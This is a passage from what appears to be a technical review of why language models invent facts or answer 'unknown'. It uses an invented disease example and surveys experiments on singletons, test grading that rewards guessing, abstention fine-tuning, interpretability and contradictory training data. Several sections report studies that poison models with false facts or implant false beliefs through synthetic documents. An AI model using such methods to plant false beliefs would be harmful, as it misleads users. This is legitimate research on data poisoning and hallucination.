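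Kalai and colleagues note that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and output "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would predict ordinary text very badly, so training on the cross-entropy loss does not produce it.

### Experiments on singletons and invention

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how often models invent facts at different singleton rates. They started with bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They set the singleton rate by varying how often records were repeated. Each trained model then generated 10,000 records.

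As the share of singletons rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The theorem allows the share of false records to be lower than the share of singletons because it subtracts a measure of poor calibration, which also increased with the share of singletons.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 language models on 10,000 invented biographies, and again found fewer false statements when there were fewer singletons. They also tried to make the models overconfident. In one test with a small T5 model, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times each near the end of training, and false statements fell by about 40 per cent.

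Which remedy worked depended on the type of model. In the GPT-2 models, which generate text from left to right as current assistants do, repetition near the end increased false statements. Repetition at the start reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent.

Even where this method works, it does not help the model state a fact like the one about the Oslin virus. Miao and Kearns suggest that it shifts probability towards the repeated facts and away from uncertain statements, among which the model cannot tell singletons from plausible falsehoods. A singleton that was not repeated would then become less likely, along with the falsehoods. They suspect that repeating the singletons would work better, but each of those facts would then appear in training several times instead of once.

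The biographies in the experiments also give a value for every attribute, and none is described as unknown. The experiments can therefore show how often a model invents an answer, but not when it would answer "unknown" instead.

An invented answer is sometimes right. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. In these fields, known results make some unseen candidates more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a one in twenty chance of being true, a model that proposes them makes, on average, one discovery for every nineteen hallucinations. A model might guess that a virus causes Varn fever, because viruses cause many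 fevers, but no pattern would help it guess the name "Oslin".

### A general habit of writing "unknown"

A large corpus contains the sentence "The cause of X is unknown" for many different diseases. A model therefore learns it as a general pattern for obscure diseases and can apply it to a disease it has never encountered. This pattern and the ninety-nine documents about Varn fever both make the model less likely to predict the fact stated in the one document about the Oslin virus.

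Suppose that after "The cause of Varn fever is", the habit alone gives "unknown" a probability of 0.6, while "the Oslin virus" starts at 0.0001. "Unknown" is then 6,000 times as probable, a difference of 8.7 nats. In the earlier illustration, one reading of the fact document added at most 1 nat, most of which soon faded. The model would therefore answer "unknown" even if the corpus contained no ignorance documents about Varn fever.

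The alternatives to Brannock's correct birthday are each much less probable. If the model would otherwise give every date the same probability, even a small trace of the newspaper notice makes 8 March the most probable date. The gain of 0.31 nats that remained after 1,000 updates in the earlier illustration would make it about 1.36 times as probable as any other date. Greedy decoding would then output the right date, although its probability would still be below half a per cent. In practice, models do not give all dates the same probability, and if 1 January were twice as probable as the others for an unfamiliar person, the same trace would be too small to make 8 March the most probable. Still, a fact needs a far smaller trace to become the most probable answer when the alternatives are many scattered guesses than when the main alternative is a single habitual phrase.

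How often a model says "unknown" also varies with the subject of the question. Reference works often give a medieval stonemason's date of birth as unknown, but they rarely do this for a living bus driver. A base model may therefore answer "unknown" for a stonemason who isn't in its training data.

A researcher could separate the habit from the effect of the ninety-nine documents by asking the same model what causes another invented fever, one that no document mentions. If the model called that cause unknown just as often, the ninety-nine documents would have added little.

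How often a base model expresses doubt also depends on the conventions of its training text, as Chen and colleagues found with their Classical Chinese model. They also tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese rinna models. They asked each model familiar and unfamiliar questions, sampled 30 answers to each, and counted phrases such as "I don't know" and "perhaps".

| Models | Main training text | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
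|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (1 model) | Classics, histories and religious texts | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| English (4 models) | Web pages linked from Reddit | 2.7–5.7% | 3.7–4.7% |
| Japanese (3 models) | Wikipedia and other web text | 0–0.7% | 0–0.7% |

No model expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The Japanese models almost never expressed doubt, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the confident style of encyclopedias.

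The models' probabilities contained information that their answers left out. The largest English model predicted real historical events much better than invented ones, with an average perplexity of 10.2 for real events and 25.7 for invented ones. Yet it continued the words "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". As the Classical Chinese model trained, the gap in perplexity between real and invented events grew, while its rate of expressed doubt fluctuated between about 2 and 8 per cent with no trend.

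Current models may behave differently from these small ones. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that models above seven billion parameters do, but they did not test any. The question sets were also small, with only five familiar and five unfamiliar questions for the Japanese models. Counting phrases is a crude way to detect doubt.

The comparison also mainly concerns subjects that the training text never discusses, such as time machines. Varn fever is different, because the statement that its cause is unknown appears in the ninety-nine documents, and the model can repeat it. A base model can therefore call the cause unknown for the same reason that it invents a population for Mars. In both cases, it continues the text in the way its corpus makes most likely.

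### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often encourages guessing, because developers want their models to do well on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

On such a test, a guess can only help. If a model's best guess at the cause of Varn fever has a one per cent chance of being right, guessing earns 0.01 points on average and abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a guess is right with probability p, its average score is then

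p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the one per cent guess scores −0.98 on average. Any threshold above 0.01 is enough to make abstaining the better choice.

Training that rewards guessing could in principle make a model state the fact about the Oslin virus. If such training stopped the ideal predictor from answering "unknown" without changing the relative probabilities of its other answers, the predictor would name the Oslin virus, the only other answer to which it gives any probability. A real model might instead give the Oslin virus a probability of 0.0001 and some well-known virus 0.002, because the well-known virus often occurs in texts about fevers. The same training would then produce a wrong answer. The model would state the fact only if the document containing it had made the Oslin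 virus more probable than any other guess.

A test's grader might count "I don't know what causes Varn fever" as an abstention but accept "The cause of Varn fever is unknown" as correct, if the person who wrote the answer key relied on the ninety-nine documents. Training on questions graded this way would reward the model for repeating the majority view.

Human preferences can also discourage a model from expressing doubt. Developers use people's comparisons between answers in post-training, and Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Zhou and colleagues that these comparisons are biased against hedged text.

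### Examples that teach abstention

Training on example answers can also lead a model to invent facts. If a developer trains a model to answer questions about facts that rarely appeared in its earlier training data, it may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has stored the fact. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) cites several studies that identify this as a cause of hallucination, and describes knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, a method for avoiding it.

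The researchers first measured what a base model could already answer. For each training question, they sampled five answers from Llama 3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. Before each answer, they showed the model three other questions with their answers. A second model judged the five answers, and the knowledge score is the share it judged correct.

The score determines each question's weight in training. A score of 1 gives the question full weight, and a score of 0 gives it a sixth of that. For questions with a score of 0, the researchers also added a special "I don't know" token after the correct answer, so the model learns to give its best answer and mark it as unreliable. In their experiments, this worked better than replacing the answer with the token.

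The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on tests of general, medical and scientific knowledge.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, knowledge-weighted | Correct answers marked "I don't know" | Share of marked answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 31.0% | 29.8% | 11.4% | 92.1% |
| Medical | 20.4% | 18.5% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| Scientific | 62.7% | 62.6% | 3.7% | 78.3% |

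The figures in the last column are highest for the general and medical tests, but the model got most of those questions wrong. On the medical test, 81.5 per cent of its answers were wrong, so marking answers as uncertain at random would have given the same figure in that column. The figures also imply that the model left about half of its wrong medical answers unmarked. Still, it marked far fewer correct answers than an earlier method, R-Tuning, which marked 75.3 per cent of its correct medical answers as uncertain.

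The method treats a fact as unknown to the model if the model never produces it, although the researchers acknowledge that a model can know a fact without producing it. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would lower the ideal predictor's probability for the Oslin virus from 1 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. If the three example questions did not change this, there would be a more than 99 per cent chance that none of the five answers named the virus. The question would then score 0, and the model would learn to mark its answer "I don't know" even though it had retained the fact as well as the training objective requires.

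Varn fever is so obscure that the training questions are unlikely to include it, so any effect would probably come from generalisation. A model trained this way learns to express doubt on questions similar to those it failed, and a question about a rare disease is probably similar to them.

Models from different developers abstain at very different rates. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented names of microbe species. The prompt allowed the answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models abstained in 66 per cent of replies and assigned the invented species to a group in 33.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano invented an answer 0.5 per cent of the time, and an assistant version of Llama 3.2-3B did so 92 per cent of the time. No training document can have described these species, so the range reflects each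 model's general tendency to abstain or guess.

### The default "can't answer" response

Lindsey and colleagues traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They built a more readable approximation of the network to find its features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped which features strengthened or weakened others. They then changed the features in the original model to check whether its answers changed as expected from the map.

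One group of features was active when the assistant said it lacked the information to answer. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated this "can't answer" group, so it seems to be on by default. When the question was about a well-known person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered. The name Michael Batkin did not activate those features, so the model gave its default response that it lacked the information.

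Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed them in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave uncertain replies, such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

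The account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *Do I Know This Entity?*, which also found patterns inside language models that detect whether a model recognises the subject of a question.

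If this mechanism is common, an assistant's answer about Varn fever depends on both how familiar the disease is and what the documents state about its cause. The table shows the answers we would then expect when exactly one document names the Oslin virus, assuming a hundred documents are enough to make a disease familiar. No experiment has tested these cases.

| Other documents about Varn fever | Is the name familiar? | Predicted answer |
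|---|---|---|
| 99 that call the cause unknown | Yes | "The cause is unknown" |
| 99 that never mention the cause | Yes | An invented cause, or "unknown" from general habit |
| None | No | "I don't know" |

In the top row, the documents make the name familiar enough to suppress the default, and they supply the sentence the model produces. That sentence is a confident claim about what medicine knows, so training that only discourages "I don't know" might not change it. In the middle row, the assistant is in the same position as with Karpathy's paper. The ninety-nine documents in the original example that say the cause is unknown therefore make the model less likely to invent a cause, but also less likely to name the right one.

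In the bottom row, no document about the virus contradicts the one that states the fact, but training on that document once leaves the virus's name too unfamiliar to suppress the assistant's default of declining to answer. The assistant would decline whether or not its weights held any information about the virus.

An assistant may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates abstention caused by missing knowledge from abstention caused by an ambiguous question or a harmful request. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that an eight-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.1 represents whether a question is answerable separately from its tendency to abstain. Such a model could represent the question about Varn fever as answerable and still reply "I don't know".

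## Experiments in which training documents contradict one another

The ideal predictor gives the Oslin virus a probability of one per cent because one document in a hundred names it. Several experiments test how closely real networks follow such a count by training them on contradictory documents. In nearly all of these experiments, the documents give rival answers rather than calling the answer unknown. The experiments are still relevant to Varn fever because they show that the effect of documents opposing a fact depends on whether they agree with each other as well as how many there are.

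### Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem

Krestnikov wrote a program that generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text with one correct worked solution and one or more wrong ones. For example, the correct simplification of 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15, and a wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. The largest model in the main experiment had 86 million parameters and trained only on this text.

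Studies of contradictory data often compare the correct answer with a single wrong one and report how often the correct one is more probable. When different documents contain different errors, this comparison overstates any preference for the truth, because probability is split among the wrong answers, as in the earlier test with two false rules.

Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have written for a problem:

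share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P(wrong))

If the corpus contains one correct solution and K wrong ones for each problem, frequency matching predicts a share of 1/(K + 1) for the correct solution, for the same reason that it predicts one per cent for the virus. This prediction does not depend on how many forms the errors can take.

The table gives the results for the 86-million-parameter model when the program introduced the errors at random. Shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities, so the fourth column covers only problems whose solutions all have the same length.

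| Wrong solutions per problem | Share predicted by frequency matching | Measured share | Measured share, equal lengths | Correct solution beats one wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

The correct share falls as wrong solutions become more common, as the count predicts, but it stays above the prediction in every row. Each row averages only two training runs. Krestnikov concludes that the preference for correct solutions does not shrink as errors become more common, but does not claim that it grows. In the bottom row, the correct solution has about a third of the probability, yet it beats a single wrong solution in three out of four comparisons because the rest is split among the wrong solutions.

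The extra share probably would not help the fact document about Varn fever. Correct solutions follow rules that hold across thousands of problems, so a model that has learned to expand brackets can predict the correct solution even when other texts contradict it. Random errors follow no rule, so a model has to memorise each one. The name "Oslin" also follows no rule, so in this respect the fact document is more like a random error than a correct solution.

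### One false rule and many scattered errors

In another version of the corpus, all the errors in one type of problem came from a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Correct and false solutions were equally common. The correct share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent across four model sizes, and closer to 50 when the solutions were equally long. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it was between 49 and 51 per cent. These models did not favour correct solutions over ones that consistently applied a false rule.

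Krestnikov also made the false rule more common than the correct one, but only with the smallest model (3.5 million parameters). Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one false solution.

| Texts that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 53% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 90% |

The right-hand column gives a share of pairs, not the probability of a false solution. In the second row, a model that matched frequencies exactly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 and so prefer it in practically every pair. The figure of 72 per cent suggests that the model follows the majority imperfectly. Even so, the majority is larger in the model's choices than in the corpus, as greedy decoding would lead us to expect. The most lopsided mixture had four false texts for every correct one, which is far from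 ninety-nine to one.

Models trained on ordinary prose also showed no preference for the truth when the falsehood was consistent. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, the models preferred the original paragraph in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons.

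Another experiment suggests that false answers compete better with correct ones when a model can predict them. Both versions of the corpus used the same list of possible wrong answers for each problem. In one version, the program picked a wrong answer at random. In the other, the last digit of a number in the problem determined the wrong answer, a pattern that a model could learn. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 54.9 per cent with random picks and 43.4 per cent with the learnable pattern. The lower figure may partly reflect weaker arithmetic, because the correct solution still had 65 per cent of the probability when the only alternative was the wrong answer selected by the pattern.

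Krestnikov has withdrawn several claims that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. One was that models are less likely to follow a false system when it takes more information to describe. The apparent evidence for this came from counting only some of the possible wrong answers. Another was that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance, a result that arose because the false solutions were shorter. A third was that models of every size assign more probability to correct solutions than to random errors. On the main corpus, only the 86-million-parameter model did.

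The result for consistent rules has an exception. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct share rose to 55.6 per cent, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the rise. The models are small, most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

Older work on images shows that a network can learn the correct label when most training labels are wrong, if the wrong labels are spread across many alternatives. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly chosen labels for every correct one. The best network still identified 91 per cent of new images correctly. A random label is right one time in ten, so a typical image had about eleven correct labels and ten for each of the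 nine wrong digits. The correct label was therefore still the most common one, even though most labels were wrong.

Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong digits more common than others, with twenty noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one.

In the Varn fever example, the number of documents needed to make the Oslin virus the most common answer depends on whether the other documents agree on a different cause. If the other ninety-nine each named a different cause, two would be enough, but if they all named the same rival cause, it would take a hundred.

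All sevens look somewhat alike, so correct labels on different images of a seven reinforce each other. Even so, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. A singleton fact, by contrast, appears in only one document, and learning the causes of other diseases does not help a model predict the name of this virus.

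### New documents against earlier training

Many experiments with factual text start from a pretrained model. Its predictions depend on what it learned earlier as well as on the new documents, so the experimenter cannot know the total number of documents that support each of the contradictory claims.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained existing models further on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen models each still ranked the true capital above the false one in 15 of 33 cases. After 1,000 per country, eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters ranked the false capital higher in 96 to 100 per cent of cases.

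The probabilities changed more gradually than the ranking. Where the smallest model still favoured the true capital after 500 statements, the true capital's lead had fallen from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. A test that recorded only the preferred answer would have shown no change, although the two answers were almost level.

Training on false capitals had only a weak effect on a different task. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, the program picked the false capital in only 3 to 21 per cent of games, compared with 0.3 to 7 per cent after training on true statements. Whether a model's answers reflect the false statements can therefore depend on how someone asks the question.

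Beyond a certain number, additional documents may do little to strengthen a false belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, on documents that state 40 false facts. The belief rate, a measure of how often the model treated the facts as true, was 8 per cent with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100 and 32 per cent with 500. The 8 per cent may overstate the effect of a single document, because models treat some false claims as true even when no training document states them.

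A minority of contradictory text also influenced models' answers in a larger test. In *ConflictBank*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued training three models on 1.06 billion tokens of text about real people and things, some of which contradicted the original facts. When a third of the text was contradictory, the rate of choosing the original answer fell by 41.5 per cent in a Llama model and 37.6 per cent in Mistral-7B. Larger shares of contradictory text lowered it further.

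That is a bigger drop than you would expect from counting alone. The original facts had a two-to-one majority in the new text and support from earlier training, so a model that always chose the most common answer should have kept nearly all of them. One possible reason is that the ratio applies to the whole mixture, and the balance for an individual fact may have been different. When Su and colleagues put a text supporting the original answers in the prompt, the models still gave those answers as often as before, so the contradictions in training did not stop them from using the prompt.

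Tong, Bai and colleagues (*When the Wrong Key Wins*, 2026) varied frequency while keeping almost everything else fixed. They invented 50 pairs of people, with two institutions for each pair, and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Each person appeared with one institution in 2 sentences and with the other in 2 to 28. The more frequent institution for one person in a pair was the less frequent one for the other. The researchers then trained the last four blocks of layers of three existing models on these sentences.

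In the test, the prompt contained both biographies and asked which person fitted a description. The question mentioned one of the institutions, but both biographies listed it, so replacing it with the other institution should have made no difference. When training had paired each person equally often with both institutions, the replacement had almost no effect. When the split was 28 sentences to 2, the replacement shifted the model's preference towards the person who had appeared more often with the institution in the question, by 0.06 nats per token in a Llama model, 0.23 in a Qwen model and 0.56 in a Ministral model.

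The preference rose with frequency in all nine training runs, but the largest shift was about nine times the smallest, even though all three models had about three billion parameters and trained on sentences in the same proportions. Tong and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that frequency affects answers, but they do not provide a general formula for the size of the effect. Their sentences also name different institutions for the same person, which is not a contradiction, since a person can belong to two.

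### Formal text and agreement with the majority

If we only count documents, we treat them all as equally influential. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a document's style affects its influence. They invented 1,000 people and gave each person two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Each set appeared in five texts of the same style, and the style differed between the two sets. After training Llama 2 7B on all the texts, they checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability in a short, plain sentence.

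Details from newspaper-style texts won 64 per cent of comparisons against those from novels and 61 per cent against those from social media posts, even though each side had five texts and counting alone would favour neither. Correctly spelled texts won 60 per cent against misspelled ones. Newspapers and scientific reports were almost exactly level. Newspaper details also won 65 per cent of comparisons when the test sentences were written like a novel, so a match between training style and test style does not explain the preference for newspapers. In the Pythia family, larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

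Li and colleagues propose that models favour these features because texts that have them usually agree with most other texts. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and wrote biographies that each began with a phrase naming one of these newspapers as the source. Some people also had biographies with no named source, and nine of these agreed with the first group's version for every one that agreed with the second's. The remaining people had only two biographies, one from each group.

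After training, the model favoured the first group for these remaining people too. When the supporting biographies were evenly split, it had almost no preference. The model therefore applied what it had learned about the sources from one set of people to its predictions about another. The preference developed gradually and levelled off at about the tenth pass through the data.

The model's internal states separated the two groups of newspapers when the source name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. This may be because the model is trained to predict text from what comes before it, so a name at the end comes too late to help it predict the biography's details.

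The preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the researchers made the supporting texts agree equally often with both styles, and it reversed when the texts agreed with the novels nine times out of ten. This is good evidence that agreement with other texts can produce such a preference. However, the experiment used artificial biographies and a model that had already been trained, so it cannot show that the original preference arose in the same way during pretraining.

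For Varn fever, the count of one in a hundred is therefore only a starting point. If the fact document is a well-written journal article and the ninety-nine ignorance documents are careless forum posts, the model may give the virus a probability above one in a hundred. Labelling reliable sources can also make a document count for more. But equally formal encyclopedias and medical reviews also call causes unknown. The comparisons of style also used the same number of texts on each side, so we cannot infer from a preference of about 60 per cent how many informal documents one formal document can outweigh.

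A report of a new discovery disagrees with the many older texts that call the question open. If such reports often disagree with most of the corpus, then under the proposed explanation, a model might learn to give them less weight. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Where a conflict shows inside the network

Two models can give the same answer even if only one was trained on conflicting documents. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for differences inside the network between such models. They continued training four models of one to four billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about either their university or their employer. For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model without the contradicting biographies.

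A network processes text in a series of layers. Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next token. They calculated the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in both copies through the middle layers. The copies differed only from layer 40 onwards, where entropy continued towards zero in the copy without conflicts but rose towards 1 in the other. If the unit is bits, a value of 1 corresponds to an even choice between two answers. The other three models showed the same late rise. The logit lens is an approximation and is less reliable in early layers, so it could have missed an earlier sign of the conflict.

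The models often still stored the answer they did not give. Pham and colleagues identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that contributed most to that answer, and strengthened their output. This made the models switch answers in 84 to 99 per cent of cases for the invented people, and in 48 to 78 per cent of cases in a similar test about real people and events.

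Pham and colleagues also looked for a common set of heads that settles conflicts of all kinds. Changing the heads that most often contributed had only a modest effect, especially for real facts. They suggest that separate groups of components retrieve each answer, and that the stronger signal determines the output. Their search was coarse and could have missed a shared mechanism, but the results give no sign that the network compares the evidence for the two answers.

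We cannot assume that a conflict over Varn fever would have the same result. For the invented people, the model had to learn two specific answers with equal support. After only one reading of the fact document, the model may learn the virus answer too weakly to give it any noticeable probability.

### From rival answers to professed ignorance

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on one document that states a fact and many that say the same fact is unknown. The closest design is in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024). Its method first trains a model on invented facts, most with many paraphrases but some with few or none. It then trains the model to answer questions about the less familiar facts with "I don't know", so that it learns to abstain when a fact is unfamiliar. The method does not vary how many texts call a fact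 unknown, so it cannot show how many would outweigh one text that states the fact.

The prediction for Varn fever therefore relies on an analogy with rival answers. The analogy is close in one respect, because documents that call the cause unknown agree with each other, as texts that follow one false rule do, and so add probability to the same answer. "Unknown" is also easier to predict than the results of a false rule, because the same word fits any disease whose cause is obscure. If an answer that competes with the true one keeps its share of the probability when it is predictable, as Krestnikov's experiments suggest, then "unknown" should keep its share at least as well as a consistent falsehood does.

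But documents that say the cause is unknown don't name another cause. The table shows how this changes the ideal predictor's answers when one document names the Oslin virus, which has a probability of one per cent in every row.

| The other 99 documents | Most probable answer | Rank of the virus among named causes |
|---|---|---|
| All name the same rival cause | The rival | Second |
| Each name a different cause | All hundred causes tie | Tied for first |
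| All call the cause unknown | "Unknown" | First |

In the bottom row, the virus is less probable than "unknown", but no other actual cause competes with it. If someone asked the ideal predictor to choose between the Oslin virus and another virus, the ninety-nine documents that say the cause is unknown would not favour the other virus. In the top row, the predictor would still choose the rival cause.

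Ignorance documents and rival documents also change the model differently during training. Each update raises the score of the token that appeared and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. An ignorance document therefore lowers the scores of all the named causes, while a rival document raises the score of the cause it names. If the model gives the Oslin virus a probability of 0.0001 and a well-known virus 0.002, an ignorance document lowers the well-known virus's score by twenty times as much as the Oslin virus's. This calculation treats the scores as independent, which they are not in a real network.

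An older document that says a fact is unknown is also consistent with a newer one that reports its discovery, whereas Paris and Berlin cannot both be the capital of France today. In most of the controlled experiments, little changes except the answer, which removes dates and similar clues, so the conflict may be sharper than in a real corpus.

A direct test could train identical models on the three corpora in the table and on a fourth in which the other ninety-nine documents mention the fever but not its cause. It would need to compare the probability of the virus with that of invented names that never occurred in training. With only one document naming the virus, the model might forget it in all four corpora. Training on fifty documents that name the virus and 4,950 that say the cause is unknown would keep the ratio at one to ninety-nine while giving the model more chances to learn the name.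 If the model still answered "unknown" but ranked the virus well above the invented names, it would have retained the fact, and the documents that call the cause unknown would have outweighed it.

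## Conditions under which one or a few documents prevail

In the Varn fever example, the fact document does not decide the answer because ninety-nine other documents compete with it and the model forgets most of what it learned from the fact document. A fact stated in one or a few documents can still prevail if something weakens the competition or makes up for the forgetting.

### A prompt that singles out the document

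If a user's prompt includes the fact document's title, the ideal predictor always names the virus. A rare name for the disease can have the same effect. Suppose ten documents about "Harrow ague" name the Oslin virus as its cause, while 990 documents call the same disease Varn fever and say that its cause is unknown. A model that matched these frequencies without learning that the two names refer to one disease would always name the virus when asked about Harrow ague and never when asked about Varn fever.

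Such a prompt removes the competition from other documents, but the model may still have forgotten the one that states the fact. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts helped a model to reproduce training passages, but those passages appeared at least twice in the corpus. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested the open model Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books that models seemed to know little about. Each of their 4,609 questions named the article and its author and offered four answers. The model chose the right answer 39.49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and did worse after further training on the texts themselves.

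Naming the document therefore did not make up for how little the model had learned from it. The evidence is indirect, because Yang and colleagues did not ask the same questions without the titles, and many of the questions require understanding a whole text.

### No competing documents

If every document that discusses the cause of Varn fever names the virus, no document competes with that claim, even if only one makes it. Whether the model learns the fact then depends on how many such documents there are. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of documents inserted into a corpus can depend more on their number than on their share of it.

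A fact's share of the training data can still matter when no document contradicts it, because unrelated text causes forgetting and takes up capacity. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in a larger corpus. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B trained on rewritten Wikipedia pages. The model's accuracy on facts from some of those pages fell as the researchers added rewritten pages on other subjects.

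An assistant may also decline to answer even when nothing in its training contradicts the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught assistants false facts by training them on tens of thousands of synthetic documents. Some of the facts were about events later than the model's original training data, so no earlier document could contradict them. Before this training, the model declined about half of the open questions about these events, saying they were too recent for it to know. It still declined about a fifth afterward.

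A single document has too little effect to overcome the model's general tendency to predict that the causes of obscure diseases are unknown. If the ninety-nine documents that say the cause is unknown were removed from the corpus, the model would need fewer documents stating the cause to predict it, but probably still more than one.

### Sources that proved reliable earlier in training

The cross-entropy loss has no term for the reliability of a source, but training on reliable and unreliable sources can change how much a model learns from each. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) demonstrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

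In the training text, random strings, or aliases, replaced the names of famous people. The text contained questions and answers about these aliases, and definitions stating which person each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions and answers, so only the tags indicated which definitions to rely on. The model answered more questions correctly about aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well as text, but it made more use of the ones tagged reliable when answering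 questions.

The difference grew as the tag became a better guide to accuracy. When it was a very good guide, a false definition with the reliable tag influenced the model's answers more than a true definition with the unreliable tag. The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It was also stronger with smaller batches, so it may be weaker in pretraining, which uses very large batches.

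When the researchers asked the model directly which person an alias stood for, it did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen before. This result does not fit the explanation, and the researchers are unsure why the model did this.

The effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the person's name came last in the definition. If this holds for other facts, "The cause of Varn fever is the Oslin virus" would benefit more from a reliable source than "The Oslin virus causes Varn fever", because a user would name the disease and ask for the virus.

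Slocum and colleagues found that credibility had little effect in more natural documents. They had a Claude model revise their synthetic documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to none. The attribution made no difference to how far the trained model accepted the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered acceptance on some tests, but it also changed much else in the documents. With 40,000 documents in agreement, the tests may not have revealed a small difference in how much the model learned from each one.

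Newer work mostly concerns sources named in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites a finding by Khan and colleagues that models consistently prefer some named sources to others. Such a preference could affect which of two reports a model follows when both are pasted into the prompt, but it is not evidence that either source had more influence in training.

A reliable source alone would probably not make a model predict a fact that only one document states. In the earlier illustration, training once on the fact document raised the log probability of the virus by 1 nat, but reaching even the ideal predictor's one per cent would have taken an increase of 4.6 nats. If the name of a trusted journal doubled the gain to 2 nats, that would still be less than half of the increase needed.

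### A fact that the model could almost predict

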